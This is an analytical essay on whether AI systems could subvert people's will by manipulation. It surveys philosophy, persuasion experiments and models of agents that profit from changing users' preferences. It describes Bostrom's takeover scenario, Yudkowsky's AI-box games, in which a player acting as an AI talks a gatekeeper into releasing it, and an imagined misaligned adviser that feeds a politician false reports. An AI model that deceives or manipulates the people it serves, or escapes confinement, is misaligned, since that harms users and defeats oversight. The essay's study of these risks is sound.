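# Whether an artificial agent could subvert a person's will through emotions, habits and routines

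## What subverting a person's will would mean

An artificial agent is a system that chooses its actions by how well they serve some outcome, whether or not it has feelings or intentions. Such software already picks the videos people watch, times their phone notifications and holds conversations with them. Philosophers, psychologists and regulators disagree about whether it could also get people to think or act against their own considered judgement by working on their emotions, habits or daily routines. Some think a sufficiently capable system could. Others reply that people are hard to influence, and that critics of advertising and propaganda have usually overestimated how well these work. A third group thinks both sides focus too much on argument, because habit and dependence can keep a person doing something long after anyone has stopped trying to convince her to do it.

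Some of this disagreement is about words. People use "manipulation" to describe both brainwashing and a pre-ticked box that wins a few extra sales, but evidence that pre-ticked boxes work is hardly evidence that brainwashing does.

### Kinds of influence

Imagine an assistant program that its maker has set to maximize subscription renewals. It keeps its user's calendar, drafts her letters and chats with her in the evenings. After reviewing her budget, she has decided to cancel her subscription at the end of the month.

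Influence is a neutral term for anything the program does that affects what she believes, wants or does. In an example from Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), a passenger influences a driver by warning of an obstacle. Persuasion is influence by offering reasons or information. The assistant might show her, accurately, that it saved her six hours of paperwork last month, which she can weigh against the price. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) also counts an open incentive, such as a discount, as persuasion because the decision stays with her. A nudge changes how the options are presented so that one is more likely to be chosen, without removing any, as when the form opens with the renewal box ticked. Deception plants a false belief, for instance that her letters will vanish if she cancels. Coercion leaves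 her no acceptable alternative, as when the program locks the only copy of her tax records until she pays. She would know exactly what had happened and why she gave in. Susser and colleagues stress that a coerced person still makes her own decision, though only one course is open to her.

Manipulation is harder to define. Suppose the assistant holds back its reminder until a night when she has written that she feels alone, then asks whether she is ready to lose the one who knows her best. It hasn't removed any of her options or told her anything about the price or the service. A working definition of manipulation is influence that bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning instead of engaging it.

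Experimenters often use "persuasion" and "manipulation" differently. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing a belief or behaviour and treats manipulation as its harmful subset. A chatbot found to be "persuasive" may therefore have given people good reasons or got around their reasoning.

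### The will, and desires about desires

The best-known modern account of the will comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he observed that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. As Sider summarizes the account in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a person's will is whichever desire produces action, and a second-order volition is the wish that a particular desire be one's will. Not every second-order desire is a second-order volition. Frankfurt's example is a psychologist who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but does not want it ever to move her to take the drug.

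Frankfurt's central example is the unwilling addict, who craves a drug, hates the craving, and takes the drug anyway. Frankfurt considers the addict's will unfree because it is not the will he wants. By contrast, a "wanton" has no second-order volitions and does not care which of his desires moves him to act. If the user of the assistant renews every month while wishing that her evening chats did not determine that choice, she is in the addict's position.

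In ordinary speech, a person's will is what she chooses and would stand by on reflection, and this is the sense that matters for subversion. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, describes something similar, which he calls higher-order goals. These are goals, such as health or a career, that people choose deliberately, revisit from time to time and can reach only by coordinating many actions. He argues that some such notion is unavoidable, because without it everything a person does uncoerced would count as satisfying her preferences, and nobody could act against her own interests.

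Frankfurt's account has trouble with influence that also changes which desires a person wants to act on. Suppose a year of conversation has convinced the user that her thrift was only anxiety and that the assistant is the best part of her day. She renews her subscription and approves of the desire that made her renew, so by Frankfurt's test nothing is wrong, even though the conversations also shaped her approval.

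For this reason, the philosophers John Christman and Alfred Mele look at how a person came to have a desire. For Christman, roughly, a person's desire is her own only if she did not resist its development, or would not have resisted had she attended to the process, and if nothing in that process disabled her ability to reflect. Mele is concerned about values that somebody instils by bypassing a person's capacity to control her own mental life. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (Klenk, 2022) applies similar reasoning to manipulation, using a variation on *Othello*. If Desdemona really had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would be true, but he could still complain about how Iago had led him to it.

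But every desire has a history, and parents, friends and shops play a part in most of them. Susser and colleagues call the wholly uninfluenced chooser a fiction and instead adopt the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an autonomous person is "part author" of her life. A historical account therefore needs a criterion for which histories are bad, and theories of manipulation are largely attempts to provide one.

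### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. It works on someone's beliefs, desires, emotions, habits or behaviour without her awareness, or by undermining assumptions she could normally rely on. The lonely-evening message qualifies because the user knows that companies want renewals but not that the reminder was held back until her mood dropped. In Susser and colleagues' martini example, friends openly parade drinks in front of someone who ought not to drink. This is temptation rather than manipulation, and he can take their game into account. If they secretly arrange for him to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated him, even though he decides better as a result.

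The account also excludes many kinds of influence. When drivers tried to log off, the ride company Uber sent them messages such as "you're $10 away from making $330!" Susser and colleagues judge that these messages exploit people's attachment to goals but are not manipulation, because they are neither hidden nor closely targeted. They would worry if the company secretly matched the earnings goal to a driver's upcoming bills.

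Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, objects to the view that manipulation must be hidden, because plenty of it happens in the open. A father spends a weekend telling his daughter that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. An employee drinks in front of a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic, openly hoping that she will relapse and lose a promotion. Klenk also argues that if manipulation must be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the target notices, so whether an act is manipulation depends on how alert the target is. Susser and colleagues reply that in the open cases, either the target could not resist, which makes it coercion, or she could and acted on bad reasons. That may save the definition, but it does little for anyone worried about the will, since an open influence that a person cannot resist is about the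 worst case there is, whether or not it counts as manipulation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) presents the philosopher Robert Noggle's view that manipulating someone means trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand. On this view, the assistant's question is manipulative if it makes her focus on losing a companion and neglect the budget, even if she sees the trick.

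Nagging and emotional blackmail are hard for this view to explain, because they can work without putting anything faulty into a person's head. In 2025 Noggle extended the theory to cover them, arguing that pressure gets people to choose against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether pressure works this way. If it does, Noggle's later theory comes closer than its rivals to capturing the worry about considered judgement. The calorie articles are still a problem for the theory, because in that case the secret influence brought the drinker closer to the standards.

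Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. By his definition, one person sets out to manipulate another if and only if the first uses some method to get the second to act, think or feel a certain way, and is indifferent to whether that method reveals any reasons the second may have for doing so.

On Klenk's account, a manipulator may care very much whether the target has good reasons, but he neglects whether his method shows them to her. The account is broad enough to include parents who distract a toddler and officials who design nudges because nudges work. Klenk accepts that breadth because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. His account also applies very easily to an optimising program, since a system that picks messages by renewal rate alone does not factor in whether they inform anybody.

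### Whether a machine can manipulate without intending to

Susser and colleagues hold that hidden influence counts as manipulation only if it is intentional, since people already expect accidents and nature to affect them in ways they do not notice. If they are right and present software has no intentions, the program in the example does not manipulate anyone, though its designers might if they intended it to influence lonely people. Philosophers who find this requirement too strict have suggested that machines manipulate in a looser sense or exert "manipulation-like" influence.

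An algorithm may manipulate people even if its designer never intended it to. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes an imaginary engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to recommend videos that interest people, measuring interest by viewing time. The algorithm ends up showing everyone insurrectionist propaganda and gun advertisements, because even viewers who are repelled by the videos keep watching. The engineer didn't foresee this, yet somebody or something seems to have manipulated the viewers.

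A second example from the same source shows that dropping the requirement of intention makes the definition of manipulation too broad. Daniel, three months sober, badly wants to drink after seeing a stranger who resembles his former partner. The stranger has affected his desires without engaging his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. The proposed fix is to add the condition that a feature's tendency to bypass people's reasoning must help explain why the feature is there. Daniel's reaction does not explain why the stranger has that face, whereas the algorithm shows propaganda partly because it keeps people watching longer than they would have rationally chosen. By the same reasoning, an assistant manipulates lonely users if its evening message was kept after testing because it raised renewals among them.

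The repaired version seems to better describe how such software comes to behave as it does. Intention still matters for deciding whom to blame and, to some extent, for what the law prohibits. It matters much less to the user, whose decision to cancel is thwarted either way. Klenk argues that whether someone has been manipulated does not depend on the capacities of whatever influenced her. Crook also sets intention aside, calling a system adversarial towards a person if it behaves as if maximising some measure whose value depends on her acting against her higher-order goals. By this definition, a system that maximises renewals is adversarial towards a user who has good reason to cancel, though it may be harmless to her neighbour who needs the service.

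### Four degrees of influence

None of these theories tells how strong an influence is. For that it helps to separate four degrees.

1. Tilting a single response. The user renews because the box was already ticked, and might well have unticked it on another day.
2. Changing a considered belief or act. She had decided to cancel, and after a conversation she concludes that she should stay.
3. Sustaining conduct she would reject on reflection. She pays month after month for something she has resolved to drop.
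4. Removing the ability to resist even when warned. Somebody explains to her exactly how the program works on her. She believes it and wants to stop, and she cannot.

Influencing a person's response, such as a click, is weak evidence of subverting her will, because people click on many things about which they have no considered judgement to violate. Changing a considered belief is a larger effect, but honest argument does that too, so the change is evidence of subversion only when combined with evidence about the method or signs that people would disown the change if they learned how it came about. Subversion in the full sense requires conduct that the person would reject on reflection. That reflection must include how she acquired the desire, or the test would miss a user who now despises her old thrift and so approves of her spending.

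The fourth degree is close to what philosophers of free will call manipulation, the wholesale reprogramming of a mind by brainwashing or direct interference with the brain. But a single compulsion would be enough for the fourth degree, even if the rest of the person's mind were intact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the popular belief in subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning as almost certainly "wildly exaggerated", which is some reason to ask for strong evidence here.

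### What emotions, habits and routines offer

Emotions affect what seems important to a person while she is deciding. Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* describes two schools of thought about how this happens. One holds that emotions make a person's values more vivid to her. The other makes the stronger claim that the feeling already is the judgement and the reasons come afterwards. On either view, whoever can change the feeling can change the decision without disputing any facts.

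A habit is a response that a familiar setting triggers even when the person no longer wants its result. An influencer who benefits from a habit does not have to keep persuading the person to act on it.

Routines determine when a person faces a choice and what state she is in at the time. A program that runs her calendar can bring up renewal at the end of a bad day. Uber similarly lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends, which leaves the driver little time to think.

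### How researchers measure influence

To learn whether the assistant's conversation changes anything, a researcher needs to know what would have happened without it. The usual method is to randomly assign people either to receive the influence or to join a control group that does not. Suppose 1,000 users talk with the assistant and 1,000 get a plain notice. If 460 of the first group and 400 of the second renew, the rates are 46 and 40 per cent, and the effect is six percentage points. This is also a 15 per cent increase relative to the control group, and an advertisement could truthfully report it that way.

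Akbulut and colleagues used a design of this sort in nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with a language model for at least five exchanges, while the control group turned over information cards. Afterwards, everyone rated the belief again and was asked to make two commitments, one in principle and one of money. The model argued for one side and the cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures what conversation adds to slanted reading material. This is a harder test than a comparison with no material at all. The researchers also distinguished propensity, or how often a system uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, or how much people change as a result. They found that propensity did not consistently predict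 efficacy.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, a shift of five points is 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received the influence will score higher than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the influence had no effect.

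So an average shift does not show control over any one person. The six points in the renewal example could mean that the conversation persuaded 60 people in 1,000 to renew and made no difference to the rest. They could also mean that it persuaded 160 and put off 100 who would otherwise have renewed. The totals are the same in both cases, and they don't identify the people affected. To show control over an individual, a researcher would have to predict reliably that a particular person will renew with the conversation and would not have renewed without it. Even so, for a company with ten million users, six points is 600,000 renewals. A small average can also include a large effect on a few people, who may be the ones with most to lose.

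Ethics also limits what experiments can test. Akbulut and colleagues point out that researchers cannot defensibly cause participants real harm, so they settled for small stakes as an indicator of larger ones. Nobody could ethically run a trial meant to keep people paying for years for something they have resolved to give up, or to find the point at which a warning stops helping. Evidence on the third and fourth degrees therefore has to come largely from products people already use, where a clean control group is much harder to arrange.

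## The case that a capable system could do it

People who think a machine could subvert a person's will argue from several premises, most of which sound ordinary, rather than from one decisive experiment. An agent whose success depends on a person doing something will do better if it makes that person more likely to do it. People's responses are partly predictable. Influencing people is a cognitive skill, like playing chess, and a system can have it without having feelings. Software can also practise this skill with more patience, on more people and with better records than any salesman. If all this holds, the reasoning goes, a system that keeps getting more capable will eventually be able to get people to do things they would reject on reflection.

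### An agent whose reward depends on people

Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018), in *An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users*, set out the incentive. They consider programs that recommend videos, choose advertisements or encourage exercise, and treat each as an agent placing a bet. For every action open to it, the agent estimates how likely each outcome is, multiplies that by what the outcome is worth to it, and adds up the results:

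EU(a, s) = Σ P(s′ | a, s) × U(a, s′)

Here, a is the action, s the present situation, s′ a situation that might follow, P its probability and U its value to the agent. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

This is standard decision theory and would describe a chess program equally well, except that here the outcomes are a person's actions. Suppose a video site's program gets 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. Its designer fixed those values, so the program can only do better by finding displays that make a click more likely. The formula has no term for whether the viewer was glad she clicked. Burr and colleagues observe that engineers often treat relevance to the user and clicks as the same quantity, though the two can differ.

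Burr and colleagues then sort the agent's methods by which part of the person's decision each one alters. The four methods are coercion, such as an advertisement she cannot skip; deception, such as clickbait; nudging; and trading, in which the agent offers her something she wants in return for the click. They call both trading and nudging "persuasion", so their use of the word covers some of what Klenk would call manipulation. The agent is not inherently biased toward any of the four methods. Trading often works best, which is why recommendation programs are useful at all, and the incentive to get clicks becomes a threat only where another method works better.

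An agent can also learn from a click that something worked without learning why. Burr and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which researchers gave a program pairs of news stories, one popular and one not, from the same section of a site on the same day. The program learned to predict better than chance which of two new stories readers would click, using only titles and short descriptions. The researchers then used the preferences it had inferred for BBC readers to rank 33 British and American outlets, and the Daily Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Sun ranked above the BBC. Burr and colleagues suggest that such programs may be learning what people cannot resist, which may differ from what they want. They may be right, but readers may also just be curious about a lurid headline and have no settled view on whether they want to read such stories, in which case the program has not overridden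 their will.

In online studies with 3.5 million people, advertisements matched to personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. These are relative increases, so a 50 per cent rise would turn two purchases per thousand people into three.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Whether influencing a user increases an agent's total reward depends on how many days of reward the agent counts. Suppose the subscription assistant from the earlier example gets a reward of 1 when its user buys a paid extra, which she might do on any day. It could send her a warm, confiding message. This would reduce its expected reward by 0.5, because some users find such messages intrusive and stop using the program, but it would raise the chance that she buys by 0.02 on each day that follows.

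An agent that looks one day ahead compares a gain of 0.02 with a loss of 0.5, and decides every evening not to send the message. An agent that looks H days ahead expects to gain 0.02 × H, which exceeds the loss when H is more than 25. The net gain from sending the message is 0.1 over 30 days and 6.8 over a year. The two agents have the same values and skill, and differ only in how many days ahead they look.

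The sum assumes that the effect lasts. If it fades by 5 per cent a day, the gains add up to at most 0.02 ÷ 0.05, or 0.4, and the message never produces a net gain, however patient the agent is. A patient agent can gain from sending the message only if the effect fades by less than 4 per cent a day.

A program that considers only the near future could still manipulate people, though. A company might try two versions of such a program for six months and keep whichever sold more. The version it kept would send the message without looking ahead, because the company had chosen it for its results over those six months. Many useful kinds of influence also work immediately. *Risks from AI persuasion*, a forum essay, points out that persuading people and holding their attention suit machine learning well, since attempts are short and feedback is plentiful.

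### Serving preferences that the agent can change

An agent can also gain by changing what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this mathematically. Its model lets preferences change over time, including through the agent's own actions, whereas the usual models score everything an agent does by one fixed set of preferences.

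In the paper's main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially rates a showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later showing at +100. If the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at the time of each showing, the total is zero after two showings and positive from the third. Any such system that counts three or more steps will therefore convert him, and its measure will count the result as good for him.

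Carroll and colleagues also prove a general result for simple cases in which a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return to the first. If the agent can get a higher average reward from the changed person than it ever could by leaving her as she was, then its best policy over a long enough horizon is to change her. Shortening the horizon removes this incentive but can create others. For example, clickbait gets clicks now but loses users' trust later, so a recommender with a short horizon shows it when one with a longer horizon would not. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

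The paper compares eight standards a designer could use to judge the agent's behavior, and finds that each either rewards influence that people may not want or forbids so much that the system is of little use. Scoring everything by Bob's original preferences protects him, but the same rule would have a therapy chatbot keep encouraging whatever unhealthy thinking its client arrived with. Scoring by his final preferences gives the agent a reason to shape them. The most cautious rule permits only actions that every version of the person would accept as at least as good as the agent's doing nothing, and in Bob's case the agent could then do nothing at all.

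Frankfurt's account had the same problem with the user who came to approve of her own spending. The mathematics describes this problem precisely but does not solve it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot directly express a preference about how one's preferences change, which is close to what Frankfurt meant by a second-order desire. A designer who wants to forbid manipulation must also define it. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, another forum essay, doubts that a clean definition exists, because the everyday notion depends on confused intuitions about free will. *Agency engineering* adds that even a system that faithfully pursues what people intend may change their intentions along the way.

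Bob is a toy example, and Carroll and colleagues chose the numbers. They assume that the system can convert him with a single showing and prove that a common objective would then reward it for doing so. The proof provides no evidence about whether any system could convert a real person like Bob.

### Bostrom's superpower and Yudkowsky's box

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among six "superpowers" that could help an AI take control of the world, along with others such as hacking and strategic planning. The reading-group summary *Superintelligence 8* explains that an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilization combined. A system with this superpower could talk its way out of confinement and recruit supporters. A system that lacked it could develop it if it were good enough at AI research.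 Bostrom doubts that anyone could safely confine such a system because, as quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, "Human beings are not secure systems".

Bostrom's definition ranks the manipulator above everyone else but doesn't establish how much anyone can be manipulated, so even the best manipulator may fail. The computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence facing humans to a human facing a mouse, but Davis asks whether it might be more like an elephant facing a mouse.

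Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, tried to show by experiment that people are insecure in Bostrom's sense. He kept meeting people who proposed to seal a superhuman AI inside a computer and refuse to let it out. In 2002 he offered to play the AI over a private text channel while one of them played the gatekeeper. Gatekeepers could resolve in advance not to give in, but they had to keep talking for at least two hours. If they held out, he would pay them $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Nathan Russell let him out in March and David McFadzean in July.

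Yudkowsky wrote down rules after the second game, and he says he had already followed the ones for the person playing the AI. That person may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing that the AI is released does not count. The gatekeeper may reply with logic, illogic or flat refusal.

Nobody outside the games knows what he said, because the players agreed to reveal only the outcome so that sceptics could not read the transcript and decide that they would have held firm. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky disclosed three more games, which he played for larger stakes against people who seemed more curious than convinced. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped. He has said of his method only that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way". Other people have since played the game, and one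 posted an account called *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*.

Yudkowsky himself calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. They do count against the claim he set out to test, that no words could move someone who had made up his mind. But the gatekeeper was playing a game and had no real AI to release. After two hours he might have decided that the other player had argued well enough to deserve the win, or that letting the AI out would usefully alarm people. Without a transcript, nobody can tell whether he let it out for such a reason or because his will was overpowered. The rules also required him to stay in the conversation, whereas a person at home can leave.

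### Conversation as a control loop

Louis Rosenberg, an entrepreneur and chief scientist at Unanimous AI, thinks the danger could arise before superintelligence. In *The Manipulation Problem* (2023), he compares a persuasive chatbot to a thermostat, which measures the temperature, checks it against a target and adjusts the heat. A chatbot working for a sponsor would try an argument, sense the reaction, adjust its tactics and try again. He grants that salespeople do this too, but says a machine might also read tiny changes in a person's expression, complexion and pupils, and record whether she is most easily swayed by facts, emotional appeals or her insecurities. In *AIs are not Jobs-ian bicycles of the mind* (2026), he extends the idea to smart glasses and earbuds that would see and hear whatever their wearer does and whisper advice all day.

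However, feedback directs an influence without supplying its strength. Rosenberg's loop would find the best thing to say to each person, but even that might not be enough to subvert their will.

Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, a platform for building conversational agents, from 2007 to 2014. In MIT Technology Review's *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*, she writes, "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got." She says the agents could double sales and increase people's use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. Her account deserves some weight because she had watched tens of millions of interactions, but she reports no control group.

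*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post from 2026, describes an imagined case in which a busy politician has an AI adviser that has been right for months. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells her, falsely, that a long-serving human adviser is undermining her, and it arranges for the reports and letters she sees to support the claim. She has no special reason to check it, and checking everything would make her slower than rivals who trust their AIs. The AI does not have to overpower her judgement, because it is usually sensible to rely on a source with an excellent record.

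This scenario seems the most plausible, and it needs the fewest assumptions about human weakness. It is also a case of deception, since the politician reasons well from false information and would change her mind if she learned the truth and believed it. The post's writer expects AI to get most people to do something slightly crazy, but doubts that it could convince them that 1 + 1 = 3.

### Tricksters and coercive groups

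People have already done to each other much of what these writers fear from machines. In New York in the 1840s, a swindler called William Thompson struck up conversations with strangers and asked whether they had the confidence to lend him their watches until the next day. Some did, and the newspapers named him the "confidence man". Online romance fraudsters now court people for months before asking for money, and some victims keep paying after their families or banks have warned them. These victims are under the third degree of influence, in which people do things they would reject on reflection. Such cases usually fall short of the fourth degree because the victims don't believe the warnings.

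Coercive groups have gone further. In November 1978 more than 900 people died at Jonestown, the settlement in Guyana that the preacher Jim Jones had built for his followers. Most died from poison he had ordered them to take. About a third of the dead were children, and armed guards stood by, so not all of the deaths can be counted as choices. Jones had also moved his followers far from their relatives and controlled most of what they heard about the outside world.

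Most people who meet such groups do not join them. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), the sociologist Eileen Barker followed about a thousand people who attended the Unification Church's residential workshops near London in 1979, when critics were accusing the church of brainwashing. Around nine in ten did not join, and most of those who did left within two years.

These precedents show that ordinary human skill can lead some people into ruinous conduct. They are not evidence that a manipulator can do this to anyone he chooses, because a trickster approaches many strangers and works on the few who respond. Software could find those few far more easily. If one person in a thousand is susceptible to a certain approach, a fraudster must search for victims and can work on only a handful at a time, whereas an agent with ten million users already has 10,000 such people, along with records that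 might identify them. The agent normally lacks the control that Jones had over a person's surroundings through isolation, guards, and neighbours who all professed the same belief.

### From some influence to control of the will

Hardly anyone disputes that there is an incentive to manipulate people, and advertisers could not make a living if people's responses were wholly unpredictable. Some swindlers stay calm while working on their victims' emotions, which suggests that a manipulator need not share the feelings it exploits. Computers can keep records, run large numbers of trials and continue for as long as needed. Researchers have trained programs to exploit patterns in people's choices in laboratory games, and some systems have manipulated people without being instructed to. It follows that capable systems will influence many people in directions that suit the system's goal.

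Predicting what a person will do does not by itself give an agent control over her. As a commenter on *Agency engineering* points out, nobody becomes unfree because somebody else can predict her. An agent that knows its user will cancel on the 30th has no control over that decision unless it can do something to change it. Small influences might add up to a large one, but only if they last and the user neither tires of the messages nor realizes they are meant to influence her.

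The argument also assumes that a machine could become much better than humans at influencing people. Programs now beat every human player at chess, but they can't do the same at noughts and crosses, because a careful child can force a draw against any opponent. If influencing people is like chess, then the tricksters and cult leaders of the past were beginners, and we can infer little from their low success rates about what a machine could do. If it is more like noughts and crosses, at least for decisions that people care about and have time to think over, extra intelligence will soon stop helping.

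*Risks from AI persuasion* argues that a brief conversation with an untrusted party is unlikely to achieve much, because people whom strangers could easily talk into important acts would have fared badly in evolution. Friends and partners probably have far more effect, but until now this kind of influence has been limited because few people are willing to spend the many hours it takes on somebody else. An AI system could spend those hours. On this view, even a system with no more than human skill could influence people a great deal if they came to treat it as a friend.

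## The case that people are hard to influence

Sceptics doubt that software could achieve much by manipulating people, even if it has reasons to try and keeps trying. Political parties, advertisers and governments have put a great deal of money and skill into changing what people do, but studies with control groups usually find small effects. Some sceptics also think that people evolved to be hard to influence.

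### Why people check what they hear

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes the evolutionary argument in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). If early humans had believed whatever anyone told them, speakers would have exploited them, and listeners who ignored everybody would have done better. Eventually nobody would have listened, and talking would have been pointless. Since people still talk and listen, Mercier concludes that listeners must be fairly good at telling helpful messages from harmful ones.

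Mercier calls people's ability to evaluate what they are told "open vigilance". They compare a claim with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and means well, and weigh any reasons given. *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his summary of his book *Not Born Yesterday*, treats belief in wild rumours and quack medicine as failures of mechanisms that generally work. The New York Journal of Books review of the book quotes his view that "influencing people isn't too easy, but too hard".

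Mercier also rejects the popular idea that a tired or distracted person will believe anything because she has stopped thinking critically. He thinks that being open to other people's claims is more mentally demanding than rejecting them, so someone who cannot think properly falls back on what she already believed. If so, a manipulator who weakens a person's reasoning makes her more stubborn. This argument applies best to manipulators who want to plant a belief. The subscription assistant that waits for a lonely evening only has to get its user to put off cancelling, which requires no new belief.

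People who accept a false story may still do little about it. In 2016 a rumour spread that Hillary Clinton and her campaign chief ran a child sex ring from a pizzeria in Washington. According to Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, millions of believers passed it on, and one man went to the restaurant with an assault rifle. Mercier argues that most of the others did not act because they never held the belief in a way that guided their actions.

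The anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, in its *Book Review* of Mercier, accepts that people are discriminating but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. The doubt seems justified, because the evolutionary argument only requires that listening benefit people on average, which it can do even if a few deceivers ruin the people they target. Vigilance also evolved among human speakers, who had limited time and whose neighbours knew their reputations. A program that gives good advice for months passes every test on Mercier's list, as the politician's AI adviser did before it lied to her.

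*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder 2026) offers a different reply, that the easiest way to influence someone is to find an act that really is in her interests and show her true evidence of it. An AI could be extremely good at finding acts that benefit both the person and itself, and vigilance would not stop it, because there would be nothing false or harmful to detect. Binder is probably right that this sets a minimum for how persuasive AI could become. But a person who knowingly accepts a good deal would stand by it on reflection, so this kind of influence does not subvert her will. Mercier's argument therefore works well for strangers who obviously want something, but much less well for a source that has earned trust and then abuses it.

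### Attention, and opinions people already hold

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts that chatbots can persuade. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that chatbots beat even champion debaters in experiments. But Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and he thinks changing a view they already hold is harder still.

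Experimenters get people to talk to a chatbot by paying them, which campaigns cannot do. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections that used chatbots to text voters. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted replied, and between 10 and 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Out of 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations.

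The cost of reaching people also limits how much money AI can save. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a campaign using language models would pay $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is useful but modest, even though a chatbot's text costs almost nothing to generate.

Even a patient agent gains little from influence that soon wears off. A person who has held an opinion for years has usually collected reasons for it and friends who share it, and these remain after a conversation ends. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) tested online political advertisements that people saw more than 1.1 million times. They found only a small effect on how precincts voted, and note that such effects tend to fade quickly.

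The attention problem applies mainly to outsiders, though. A woman who opens her assistant every morning to see her calendar already gives it the attention that the campaign's chatbot had to ask for. The assistant can also repeat a message when its effect fades. So scarce attention protects people from most parties that want to influence them, but not from the few programs they use all day. Simon's point about settled opinions applies to those programs too, and repetition may not change such opinions, since repeated messages also annoy people.

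### What election campaigns achieve

Elections are a good place to look for effective influence, because the stakes are high and professionals run the campaigns. Researchers can test a campaign by choosing at random which voters it contacts. Kalla and Broockman (2018), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 such experiments and found that the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They then ran nine more, which also averaged zero and provided about ten times as much statistical evidence on personal contact as all the earlier ones together.

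They did find exceptions. Contact long before election day could move people when the researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect faded before the vote. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and they had worked hard to identify persuadable voters. In HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*, Broockman says campaigns need more creativity because one small tweak is unlikely to help. He and Kalla had found large, lasting effects from doorstep conversations about LGBTQ rights. Canvassers can apparently achieve much more on other subjects than in a general election, where people have a party label to guide them and many made up their minds years ago.

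Broadcast advertising has an effect only slightly above zero. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, some participants watched one or two current campaign advertisements, from 49 tested in all, while a control group watched an advertisement for car insurance. On average, a campaign advertisement moved people's opinion of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance even with so many participants.

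A small average effect can hide a few very susceptible people. Coppock and colleagues designed their study to look for them, comparing Democrats, Republicans and independents, battleground and safe states, attack and promotional advertisements, and early and late stages of the campaign. The effects were similarly small everywhere, which rules out a large effect confined to one of these groups, such as independents. The study could still have missed a few susceptible individuals, because the researchers did not measure personality, interest in politics or how much people like to think things through.

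Direct evidence shows that such groups exist and that an organisation can find them. A brief by Kalla and Broockman describes how the canvassing group Working America ran small experiments early in its campaigns to see who responded, then sent its canvassers to similar voters. In one state, this method produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. This supports the reply that some people are easier to move than others and that experiments can reveal which. But most conversations did not change anyone's vote, even among the people this method picked out.

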